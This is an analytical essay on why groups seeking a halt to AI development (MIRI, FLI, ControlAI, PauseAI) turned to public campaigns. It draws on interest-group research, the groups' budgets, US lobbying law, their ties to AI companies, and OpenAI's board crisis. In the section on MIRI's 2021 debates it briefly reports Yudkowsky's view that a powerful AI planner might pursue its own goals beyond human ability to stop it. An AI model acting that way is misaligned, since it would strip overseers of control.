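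In the late 1970s Wyn Grant, a British political scientist, divided pressure groups into insiders, which officials regard as legitimate and regularly consult, and outsiders, which they do not. Some outsiders are trying to become insiders, some lack the skills or resources to do so, and others want changes so large that they see no point in seeking insider status. A campaigner protesting outside an AI company may have failed to get a meeting, or may think that a meeting would be a waste of time.

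A group can be a loser in Schattschneider's sense without being an outsider in Grant's. A campaigner who has lunch with a chief executive every month but never persuades him has as much reason to go public as one who can't get a meeting. Later researchers have mostly measured access, because it is easier to ask a group whether it gets meetings than to find out whether the meetings change anything. Their results are therefore a better test of whether groups go public because they lack access than of whether they do so because they are losing.

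### Most groups use both strategies

Public campaigning is not only a substitute for access, because groups with good access also campaign publicly. In *Advocacy Strategies in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg drew a random sample of 303 nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) active at the United Nations, and 224 completed telephone interviews in 2011 and 2012. About 70% of those interviewed commonly used at least one inside tactic and one outside tactic. About 70% commonly dealt with UN or government representatives, and about half commonly ran campaigns, protests or events.

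Most of these NGOs had formal accreditation at the UN, so the sample contains few complete outsiders. It can show that insiders often go public, but it is weaker evidence of what groups do when nobody will talk to them.

For *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Ken Kollman interviewed the leaders of dozens of American interest groups and compared their tactics with opinion polls. He argued that public campaigns show politicians how much voters care about an issue and can also make more voters care. Both effects help even lobbyists with excellent access, so insiders also have a reason to campaign. PauseAI argues that its protests have the same two effects.

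Groups with more money do not seem to give up public campaigning either. Antoine argues in *Lobbying global venues* that groups lobbying global institutions invest in both direct lobbying and public campaigning when the policy is complex and they have more resources. In Dellmuth and Tallberg's data, the number of staff an NGO employed did not predict which strategy it favoured. This counts against the idea, which they trace to Grant, that public campaigning is a "strategy of the weak".

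### Group type, members and access

Business associations and citizen groups differ in how much they campaign publicly. Dür and Mateo (2013), in *Gaining access or going public*, compared business associations, professional associations and citizen groups in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain. Dür's *The political activities of associations at the national and European levels* reports that the surveys drew about 880 replies from some 2,160 associations. The type of group strongly influenced its strategy. In Ireland, NGOs did more outside lobbying than business or professional associations, although inside tactics were the most common overall.

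The differences between types of association were largest among those with the most resources, which suggests that citizen groups don't campaign only because they lack money. If they did, richer citizen groups should behave more like business associations. Some of the difference could still be due to access to officials, since a ministry may be keener to consult a car manufacturers' association than a group that campaigns against cars.

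All four groups that want a halt are citizen groups in this sense, so even without knowing about their relations with AI companies, one would expect them to campaign in public more than a trade association does.

Groups also campaign publicly to sustain themselves. *Balancing Inside and Outside Lobbying* (Hanegraaff, Beyers and De Bruycker, 2016) draws on interviews with 232 representatives of interest groups at World Trade Organization and UN climate conferences. Public campaigning is puzzling there because most of what diplomats negotiate is far removed from voters at home. The study found that groups' organisational needs, especially the competition they faced for resources, significantly affected the balance between inside and outside lobbying. Public campaigning may help groups compete for funding because donors can see it, unlike private conversations with diplomats.

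Dellmuth and Tallberg compared access with these other influences. They scored each NGO on how far it leaned towards inside tactics, on a scale from about -3 to 3, with zero as the average. Their model predicts a score of about -0.35 for an NGO with no opportunities for involvement at the UN and about 0.20 for one with many. It predicts about -0.40 for an NGO that never tried to influence UN policy and about 0.40 for one that tried very often. Poor access is associated with more campaigning, but how often an NGO tried to influence UN policy made a somewhat larger difference.

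Wanting influence was linked to inside lobbying only among NGOs that did not collect membership fees. Dellmuth and Tallberg think this is because groups with fee-paying members have to show those members that they are doing something. The statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak (two-sided p = 0.074).

These studies also leave unclear whether officials shut out groups that attack them in public, or whether groups attack officials after being shut out. Beyers (2004) found that institutional conditions also significantly affected whether and how European associations combined public and private strategies.

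### An experiment with closed doors

In *Fight or flight*, Junk, Crepaz and Aizenberg (2026) addressed the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning levels of access to politicians in a hypothetical scenario. In June and July 2020 they sent a survey to about 7,000 interest organisations and large companies in nine European countries and at EU level, and more than 1,400 completed it. Each respondent imagined a second wave of COVID-19. Some were told that contacting politicians would be extremely hard, and others that it would not be particularly hard. Separately, the imagined lockdown lasted either two months or a year, so some organisations faced a much greater threat to their interests.

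Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their organisation was to take various actions. The table gives the average effect of each change.

| Action | Access extremely hard | Lockdown lasts a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put political work on hold | +0.63 | No clear effect |
| Invest more in political work | No clear effect | +0.35 |
| Run a public or media campaign | No clear effect | +0.59 |
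| Protest | +0.27 | +0.56 |

When politicians denied them access, organisations mostly became more likely to give up for a while. They did not turn to the media, possibly because they expected journalists to be as hard to reach as politicians. They became slightly more likely to protest, though this was clear only among organisations that already had little access in real life. The greater threat made organisations more active in general and roughly doubled the effect of denied access on protest.

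On this evidence, a worsening threat explains a public campaign better than a lack of access to policymakers does. MIRI fits this explanation because it turned to the public after losing hope in alignment research. ControlAI also fits reasonably well, since it dropped its work on deepfakes to concentrate on extinction risk.

The experiment is less informative about PauseAI. Junk and colleagues surveyed existing organisations, most of which had ordinary political work they could suspend, whereas PauseAI began as a campaign and had none. The effects were also small, and respondents were predicting what they would do in an imaginary situation.

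### When the target is a company

Nearly all of this research concerns access to governments. The four groups can get access to parliaments, but they may not have access to the AI companies. A campaigner who cannot get a meeting at OpenAI and briefs a senator instead is appealing to someone with power over the company, which is not really going public. Junk and colleagues mention earlier research on a similar move, in which firms on bad terms with their national authorities took their lobbying to transnational bodies.

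A group's target also affects its tactics. Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008), in *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, used New York Times reports of protests from 1960 to 1990 to compare how far protesters broke the usual rules when they targeted the state, a company or a university. They found strong evidence that the target shaped the form of protest. They also considered each target's weak points and how it could respond, such as by repressing protesters, helping them or making protest routine.

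Governments have many ways of dealing with critics, including hearings, petitions and elections. A citizen who wants OpenAI to stop cannot vote out its chief executive or demand a debate. She can refuse to buy its products, but one lost subscription hardly matters to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. This gives groups a reason to target legislators even if AI companies are willing to meet them, because a legislature has to give voters some way of being heard.

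### Does campaigning work better for citizen groups?

A group might also go public because it expects to win more that way. *Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) combined media analysis with more than 200 interviews about 78 European Union policy proposals. Outside lobbying succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular support in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition, but it was not inherently more or less successful than inside lobbying.

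Citizen groups may have an advantage over business groups when they lobby in public. According to The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, media attention makes citizen groups harder for policymakers to ignore, while business groups lose influence when their lobbying becomes public. *Public pressure versus lobbying*, a working paper on climate negotiations, concludes that advocacy NGOs have the most influence when they mobilise public pressure together with the media.

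Dellmuth and Tallberg also interviewed 19 UN and government representatives, several of whom disagreed, saying that NGOs relied heavily on publicity when they would achieve more by talking to officials directly. These officials are well placed to know what persuades them, but they presumably also prefer private meetings to hostile press coverage.

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence seems well suited to the conditions that De Bruycker and Beyers describe, since its signatories form a broad coalition and its demand is easy to understand. It is less clear whether a halt has the necessary public support.

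### Budgets and donors

FLI is by far the richest of the groups whose finances are well known, and it campaigns a great deal. This is evidence against the idea that the groups went public because they were too poor to do anything else, since the richest would then campaign least. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a holding of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, worth more than $600 million on paper, though selling so many coins would have lowered the price. FLI therefore does not need protests to attract members' fees, and it could afford years of private lobbying.

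MIRI is much smaller but was also financially secure when it changed course. It spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Much of that money came from gifts in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, gave about $7.7 million in 2020. The next year, an anonymous donor gave about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency and Buterin gave about $4.4 million.

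MIRI's earlier donors had supported alignment research, and in 2024 it said it did not know how many of them would pay for communications and policy work. If too few did, it would have to change its plans drastically. It thought fundraising might also become easier, because the new message was simpler and less technical. Still, a group that chose its strategy mainly to please donors would probably not have risked losing their support.

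Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, about what MIRI spends in six weeks. Spread evenly over 15 countries, that would be roughly $13,000 per country per year. In mid-2026 they expected PauseAI's money to last until October, so it needed new donations by then to keep paying its staff.

Money probably shapes PauseAI's strategy. It could not afford many experts whom an AI company would want to consult, but it has a lot of volunteers with some free time. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to new cities, helps local people hand out flyers and organise an event, and then connects them to other groups on a monthly call. This work builds a constituency cheaply, but it would be no use in negotiating with Google.

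ControlAI also depends on donations, and it has asked for $50 million a year. Its plan suits donors who want to see results, because it can count briefings and signatures. A group that spent a year in confidential talks with an AI company would have much less to report. This does not mean that ControlAI chose its plan for this reason.

### Staff and skills

Most of PauseAI's early volunteers were new to organising and advocacy. The group trained dozens of them at its first conference, PauseCon, in 2025, where they learned about AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. As more members learn to organise, PauseAI will find it easier to recruit and harder to switch to private persuasion, even if that later looks more promising.

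MIRI chose its new plan before it had the staff to carry it out. Its existing staff were alignment researchers, who had much more in common with the technical staff of AI companies, so it had to hire writers and governance researchers. If MIRI had chosen its targets to suit its skills, it would probably have stayed closer to the companies. It had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, according to Roko, who asked on a forum in 2024 what the institute was doing. A member of MIRI's new communications team replied that 2024 had looked quiet from outside largely because MIRI was working on changing its strategy.

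### Legal limits on lobbying

501(c)(3) charities such as MIRI cannot make lobbying a substantial part of their work. That limit is vague, but most charities can choose a test based on spending instead. A charity may then use 20% of the first $500,000 it spends for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total lobbying. No more than a quarter of this allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about particular legislation.

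Under this test, a charity with a budget of $6.5 million, the low end of MIRI's forecast for 2025, could spend about $475,000 on lobbying, including up to about $119,000 on grassroots lobbying. The law therefore restricts mass emails about a bill more tightly than private meetings about it. But a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone does not normally count as lobbying, because it is not about a particular bill. A proposed treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives start negotiating it, so MIRI can promote its draft treaty freely for now.

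The tax law on lobbying does not apply to conversations with companies, so a charity could spend its entire budget on persuading OpenAI to stop. The law may help explain why MIRI writes books and draft treaties while ControlAI, as a 501(c)(4), organises letters to Congress. But it cannot explain why either group prefers legislators to AI companies, because it makes working with legislators harder.

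### Large funders

PauseAI calls its work "badly neglected", and its budget looks small beside what donors spend on AI safety research. A small budget does not prove that the largest funders refused to support a halt, because PauseAI may have approached few of them or asked when it had little to show.

A large funder might refuse for several reasons. Da Rui and Fournes report a fairly common view in AI safety that public support has little value, or that a strong enough movement would be too hard to build in time. A funder might also fear that a movement will drift or become partisan. Da Rui and Fournes themselves list the risk that PauseAI will take money that could do more good elsewhere, and say they try to attract donors who would not otherwise give to AI safety.

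Foundations also have a legal reason for caution. A private foundation in the United States pays a heavy tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, although it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Even a foundation that agreed with ControlAI might therefore find it simpler to fund research. Individual donors usually cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) organization.

If large funders do avoid public campaigns, the groups cannot have chosen these campaigns because they were short of money. A group that wanted as much money as possible would do better to offer those funders alignment research.

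### Can public pressure open a company's door?

Campaigning can also help a group gain access to companies. A company loses nothing by ignoring a polite critic with no supporters, but it may prefer a meeting to a fight with a critic who can embarrass it in front of customers, future employees and regulators. Some supporters of a pause think such pressure would help everybody who works on AI safety, including independent testers who currently depend on a company's goodwill to examine its models.

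They often point to animal welfare. The Humane League negotiates with food companies over how their suppliers treat animals, and it also organises protests against companies that refuse to change. More radical activists can make its demands look moderate. For example, after activists break into a supplier's farm, a supermarket manager may be more willing to talk to someone who only wants larger cages.

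An AI company might respond to a protest by treating everyone who worries about safety as an enemy, and researchers who rely on its models could lose access even though they had nothing to do with the protest. PauseAI tries to avoid the radical role for a related reason. Da Rui and Fournes want its protests to look mainstream because they think being seen as rebels would make it less credible to the ordinary people it hopes to organise.

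PauseAI's campaign against Google gives the argument some support, since it seems to have led the company to name some of its outside testers. But naming testers costs a company almost nothing. Better conditions for hens add a little to the cost of an egg, which a supermarket can pass on to customers. A halt would take away the product that an AI company's revenue and investment depend on. Bad publicity may be enough to get campaigners a meeting, but the company would need a much stronger reason to agree to a halt.

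## What access to AI companies each group has had

MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could reach the founders of AI companies long before they campaigned for a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find an early investor, and FLI invited company leaders to private conferences. ControlAI's founder came from an AI start-up. Only PauseAI began without ties to the industry.

If a group turned to public pressure because it lacked access to AI companies, we would expect that it had first asked them to listen and been refused, or had lost contacts it used to have.

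### MIRI's early ties to DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up MIRI in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders planned to build smarter-than-human AI themselves, as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, though it still expected to build the AI. In a talk online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a friendly AI and that the institute would be the one to do it.

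In 2013 MIRI softened its mission to say it would build such a system only "as necessary". That October its leaders discussed strategy with a few outsiders, including Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Stanford and now the chief executive of Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them he had never had much hope of approaching some AI project decades later with a set of research results. His doubts about persuading other developers therefore predate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

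By then Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find an investor. In 2010 two of its founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, went to the United States to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. This account comes from *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, and DT Next also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Business Insider reported that Thiel invested about $2.25 million.

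Hassabis might well have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. He later said that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess.

Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next. But Yudkowsky thinks the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. The founders took his warnings seriously but concluded that they should build the technology themselves. Yudkowsky had once concluded that his own institute should build it.

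### The failure of MIRI's research

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. In 2017 it added a more practical programme to look for new ways to build AI that people could understand from the start. MIRI hoped that a careful, well-guarded project would eventually build an aligned system just powerful enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. It did not insist on running that project itself, so it needed somebody with a lot of money and computing power to take its ideas seriously.

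In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them, partly because it worried that they might help others build more capable AI. MIRI's own decision must have made it harder for researchers at AI companies to use or criticise its work.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the practical programme had "largely failed" and that the institute was looking for another plan.

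MIRI still had plenty of contact with company researchers. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares held long written debates with Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, and others. MIRI published the debates. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could do research good enough to save the world without being dangerous. Yudkowsky thought any such system would be so good at planning that people could not easily stop it from pursuing its own goals. Ngo thought AI might do a lot of useful science before it became that kind of planner. Neither changed the other's mind on the main question.

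At least one person at an AI company, Ngo at OpenAI, was willing to listen to MIRI. But he did not run the company, so OpenAI would presumably have kept training larger models even if Yudkowsky had persuaded him completely.

### MIRI's January 2024 strategy update

MIRI changed direction during 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive around that time, explained in a January 2024 update that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become slightly more hopeful that governments would agree to stop AI development. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same reasons, describing the institute as "increasingly pessimistic" about alignment and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments.

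The first reason was partly that time seemed short. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made it seem more likely that companies could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a human across most tasks) was nine years away.

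The second reason was the public's reaction. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023 and wrote an article for TIME in March, which was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Many readers with no background in AI responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone how likely AI was to cause doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

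Bourgon does not cite distrust of AI companies, or lost access to them, as a reason for relying on public pressure and treaties. He wants to keep superintelligence away from "malicious or incautious actors", which could include a company, but he doesn't name one. He counts company leaders among the causes for hope, because the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

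He also describes a change in MIRI's audience, which had mostly been people who might do technical work on alignment, many of them at AI companies. MIRI now wanted to influence policymakers and anyone who might influence them, including AI researchers and the general public. After 2023, an OpenAI researcher who agreed with MIRI was valuable to it mainly because policymakers might listen to her, and less because she might help solve alignment.

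Bourgon probably had no lost contacts with AI companies to hide. An organisation might leave an embarrassing reason out of an official document, but MIRI had already admitted that its main research programme had failed, which is more embarrassing than getting no reply from OpenAI.

In his TIME article, Yudkowsky expressed distrust of the AI companies' competence and described a coordination problem. He wrote that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and that DeepMind had no plan at all. He also wrote that many of the researchers building these systems expected a catastrophe, said so more readily in private than in public, and believed they could not stop it on their own. He seems to have known what people inside the companies were thinking.

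More access would also have been of little use to MIRI by then, because Yudkowsky and Soares would have advised any AI company to give up its main business. According to a footnote in the update, they think humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather make people smarter first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

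### FLI's private conferences

FLI worked with the companies more closely and for longer than MIRI did. Several of its founders had good connections. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, was already a DeepMind investor, and Viktoriya Krakovna later became a safety researcher there.

In January 2015, less than a year after it started, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico without journalists. DeepMind's three founders attended, along with Elon Musk, Yudkowsky, Soares and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and later co-founded OpenAI. The participants drew up an open letter on research to keep AI safe and beneficial, which DeepMind's founders signed. Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research, and FLI divided about $7 million among 37 projects in its first round of grants.

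FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. It produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One was that teams should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety in a race. Another was that AI able to improve itself rapidly would need strict safety and control measures. Hassabis and Sutskever signed the principles.

In 2018 DeepMind and its founders also signed an FLI pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

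FLI's access brought money and promises but little restraint. The principles had no deadlines, inspectors or penalties, and companies raced anyway. Nine years after Asilomar, FLI was calling for outside pressure to make AI companies limit recursive self-improvement, a danger the companies' leaders had acknowledged in those principles.

While FLI was still on good terms with AI companies, it lobbied the European Union to cover general-purpose systems in its AI Act. It seems to have regarded private persuasion and regulation as compatible.

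### The 2023 letter

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. If the companies did not do this quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Musk and a few DeepMind researchers. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought the letter was "asking for too little to solve it".

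No leading company agreed to the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement on extinction risk two months later. He did not strictly break the policy, because he signed as an individual. Individuals could also have signed FLI's letter, but the later statement differed in that it asked nothing of Anthropic.

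Musk had funded FLI's research grants and was probably the letter's most famous signatory, but he had registered his own AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before FLI published the letter, and he launched it in July. If FLI could not keep one of its best-known supporters from competing to build AI, more meetings with his rivals would probably not have stopped them either.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the Guardian in September 2023 that many of the corporate leaders he had spoken to privately wanted a pause, but were trapped in a race with one another and couldn't pause alone. He was blaming a coordination problem rather than a lack of contact. The leaders may have told him what he wanted to hear, but he was clearly still talking to them six months after the letter.

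The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) no longer gives companies a chance to stop voluntarily first. In May 2026 Anthony Aguirre, another FLI co-founder, responded to a new White House working group on AI by saying that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", according to FLI. FLI now seeks allies who have no part in building AI. In 2026 it worked with Florida state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions, and it published articles about AI for Protestants and Catholics.

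FLI still has ties with the companies and sends them a survey for its AI Safety Index. It now asks them for information to use in its grades, and asks governments for the prohibition.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Tallinn tried the inside strategy by investing his own money. A four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009 convinced him that AI was a threat. He then put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including AI companies, and told Semafor that he did so to "displace money that doesn't care".

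Jaan Tallinn was an early supporter of DeepMind and sat on its board, though his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. He later offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but he did not invest.

When Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn contacted him immediately. In 2021, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million. He had mixed feelings from the start, because a company focused on safety seemed good but another competitor might speed up the race. He discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Soares around the time he made it.

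Tallinn chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who shared his worries. Muehlhauser, who sat on the board for a few years, had earlier been executive director of MIRI, the institute that now wants governments to shut the field down.

In April 2023, shortly after FLI's letter, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed. He complained that people in the industry were concerned about the problem in private but publicly avoided any step to address it. He still thought Anthropic was by far the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it had delayed its chatbot Claude to work on safety. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to cap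 the computing power that companies could use to train them.

A lack of access does not easily explain this. Tallinn had helped fund two leading companies and could speak to their founders whenever he liked, but he had much less leverage. He lost a formal vote when he gave up his seat on Anthropic's board, though one director could not have stopped Anthropic from training models, and Anthropic could not have stopped OpenAI from doing so.

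Critics say that Tallinn made matters worse by funding Anthropic, because the company might have struggled to start if he and other early investors who worried about safety had refused, and because his money looked like approval. Tallinn accepts that the appearance of approval was a real drawback. But he does not think refusing would have achieved much, because well-known AI founders raise money easily and Anthropic would have turned to ordinary venture capitalists.

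He also gives much of his wealth to AI safety, and he gives more when his investments grow. Grants from his Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. But he cannot easily sell shares in a private company, so if superintelligence arrived soon, as many of his grantees fear, much of the money might come too late to spend.

Tallinn's stake in Anthropic also gives FLI a possible conflict of interest, since FLI's Index ranks Anthropic first, though outside graders gave the company only a C+. FLI also campaigns for a law that would end Anthropic's plans, which would be surprising if the investment had made it go easy on the company.

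### ControlAI and Conjecture

ControlAI's links are to a much smaller company, the London AI safety start-up Conjecture. Gabriel Alfour, who advises ControlAI and wrote its appeal for $50 million a year with two others, founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy in 2022. They had met through EleutherAI, an online group that builds open AI models, according to Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). Andrea Miotti worked on policy at Conjecture before he founded ControlAI.

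Conjecture was never one of the leading AI companies, but its founders knew people who worked at them. Its first investors included Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who returned there in February 2023. ControlAI's founders could therefore probably have arranged to talk to someone at OpenAI, though perhaps not to anyone who could stop a training run.

Groups that want AI development halted do not seem to have tried private persuasion before campaigning. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy while the British government was preparing an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Just before the summit, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling" to AI companies, several of which published their own policies. ControlAI campaigned to keep governments from endorsing the idea, objecting that such policies let companies keep building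 more powerful systems and decide for themselves when to stop.

The declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley on 1 November did not mention scaling policies by name. It is hard to tell whether ControlAI influenced this, because diplomats had other reasons to avoid one company's preferred term. Part of ControlAI's objection has looked stronger since 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

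Leahy and Alfour also attacked people who had access. In an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they argued that many people in AI safety privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly supported weaker measures, including scaling policies. Better access would not have satisfied Leahy and Alfour, because they thought access was part of what kept other people quiet.

Alfour has another reason to prefer public institutions. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he had worried about the speed of technological change before he worried about AI. He likes to draw a graph of the largest area that a bomb costing less than a million dollars could destroy. Eventually the area covers the whole Earth, and he doubts that today's institutions could stop anybody from setting off such a bomb. He pointed out that people still live under constitutions written when everyone travelled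 by horse.

If Alfour is right about the problem, persuading one company to stop would still leave others free to continue. ControlAI's choice to lobby legislators follows naturally from his view, whether or not OpenAI would meet with him.

### PauseAI

PauseAI had no such connections. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, ran a small software business in the Netherlands before turning to AI risk, partly because of the release of GPT-4. He held PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, within weeks of starting the group, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but the office mainly lobbied the European Union, so the protest was aimed at politicians as much as at the company.

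Meindertsma could hardly have tried every way of persuading AI companies privately in a few weeks. He had no research to offer them and no money to invest, so he might reasonably have assumed that their leaders would ignore him. PauseAI therefore lacked access, but it campaigned publicly from the beginning rather than turning to the public after being shut out.

PauseAI still appeals to companies directly. In February 2024 its members joined another group, No AGI, to protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office after the company dropped an explicit ban on military uses of its models. The protesters asked OpenAI to stop working with the military and to stop trying to build AI as capable as humans. OpenAI did neither. In 2025 PauseAI asked for much less in a campaign against Google DeepMind, which seems to have worked a little better.

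### Timing

All four groups started campaigning for their present cause, or took a large step towards it, in 2023. FLI published its letter in March, PauseAI first protested in May, ControlAI campaigned before the November summit, and MIRI changed its priorities during the year. Their access to AI companies at the time ranged from Tallinn's friendly conversations with the founders of Anthropic to almost none. Loss of access probably did not drive them to the public, because these very different relationships would all have had to break down within a few months of one another.

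The obvious common cause is the success of OpenAI's models. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4 made the danger seem closer and gave millions of people a reason to listen to warnings about it. This fits the experiment by Junk and colleagues, in which organisations campaigned more in public when the threat was greater, but mostly not when they were denied access to politicians. Timing alone can't separate the two effects, though MIRI says both mattered.

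The lack-of-access explanation fits PauseAI's history best, since the group had no contacts to use. But it never had a meeting with Altman, so nobody can tell whether one would have changed its plans. The explanation fits MIRI's history badly, because MIRI turned away from technical work while company researchers were still debating with it, and its leaders had doubted for a decade that they could persuade another developer. It also fits ControlAI's history badly, because ControlAI's founders knew people in the industry and distrusted the kind of agreement that access was producing.

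FLI's history is the most informative because FLI tried working with the companies first. Over eight years, company leaders attended its conferences and signed its principles. When FLI then asked them for a major concession, they refused. The refusal is good evidence that FLI lacked leverage, but Tegmark attributed it to each company's fear of the others. A board seat or a larger investment at one company might have given FLI more leverage there without reducing that company's fear of its rivals.

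## What people inside AI companies have been able to change

People who worry about superintelligence have sat on OpenAI's board, led research teams at the largest AI companies and founded Anthropic. If groups that want a halt rely on public campaigns mainly because they lack such positions, then people who held those positions should have been able to change a lot.

People inside AI companies have had some influence on how the companies train and test their models and what they publish about the risks. It is much harder to find a case where they stopped a company for long from building something it wanted.

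### Board seats and founders

In 2017 OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger deal, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended on this partnership more than on the work the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

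None of these aims involved slowing OpenAI down. Open Philanthropy thought that if powerful AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that worked only on risk, and it wanted to be close to OpenAI when that happened.

About a year later, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors. In 2019 the company created a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

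It is hard to say what Karnofsky changed. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked it over with him wrote that he was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. The commenter was sure that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and thought it would probably have raised money and set up the for-profit arm sooner. Another participant replied that progress in AI research is partly luck, so the extra money gave OpenAI more chances of a breakthrough.

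Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI's main gain from Open Philanthropy's grant was legitimacy, because a respected funder was vouching for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

A director who persuades colleagues in private may leave no public record of it, so Karnofsky could have achieved more than outsiders can see. But other funders can learn very little from a $30 million grant if nobody can say what it achieved.

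Dario Amodei, who had led the work of scaling up GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out your own. Anthropic also hoped to set a standard that its rivals would feel pressure to match.

Founding Anthropic gave Amodei much more control over one company than a board seat would have, but no control over its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow Anthropic in publishing safety policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a California law now requires the largest developers to publish one. But Anthropic also became one of the strongest competitors in the AI race, and it cited that race when it withdrew its promise to pause.

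### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy. They had strong formal authority because the nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to a charitable mission, not to investors.

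Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind about dismissing Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

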